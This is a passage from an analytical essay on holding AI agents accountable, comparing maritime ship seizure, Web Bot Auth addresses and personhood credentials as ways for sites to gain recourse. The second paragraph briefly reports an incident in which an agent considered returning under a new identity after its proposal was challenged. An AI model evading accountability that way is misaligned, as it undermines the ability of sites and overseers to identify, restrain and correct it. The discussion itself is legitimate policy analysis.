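Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that holding an AI agent accountable requires a stable address at which others can identify it and impose consequences. They compare an agent without a known owner to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court seize the ship and sell it to pay for the harm. They suggest that a court might similarly seize the money an AI agent uses to operate.

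A Web Bot Auth address gives a site some recourse, because the site can block it or complain to the domain's owner. But the operator has no money at stake and can abandon the address. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's incident considered returning under a new identity after someone challenged its proposal, so an address that costs nothing to replace might not have restrained it. A registration that includes a verified company name or a deposit would give a site more recourse.

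With personhood credentials, a service can ban a pseudonym, and the holder cannot get another from the same issuer. A ban may be enough when someone abuses a free trial, but not when someone's agent causes serious damage, because the service still does not know whom to sue. If the fan's agent broke the seller's rules, the ban would apply to her, while a signature could lead the seller to the agent's developer.
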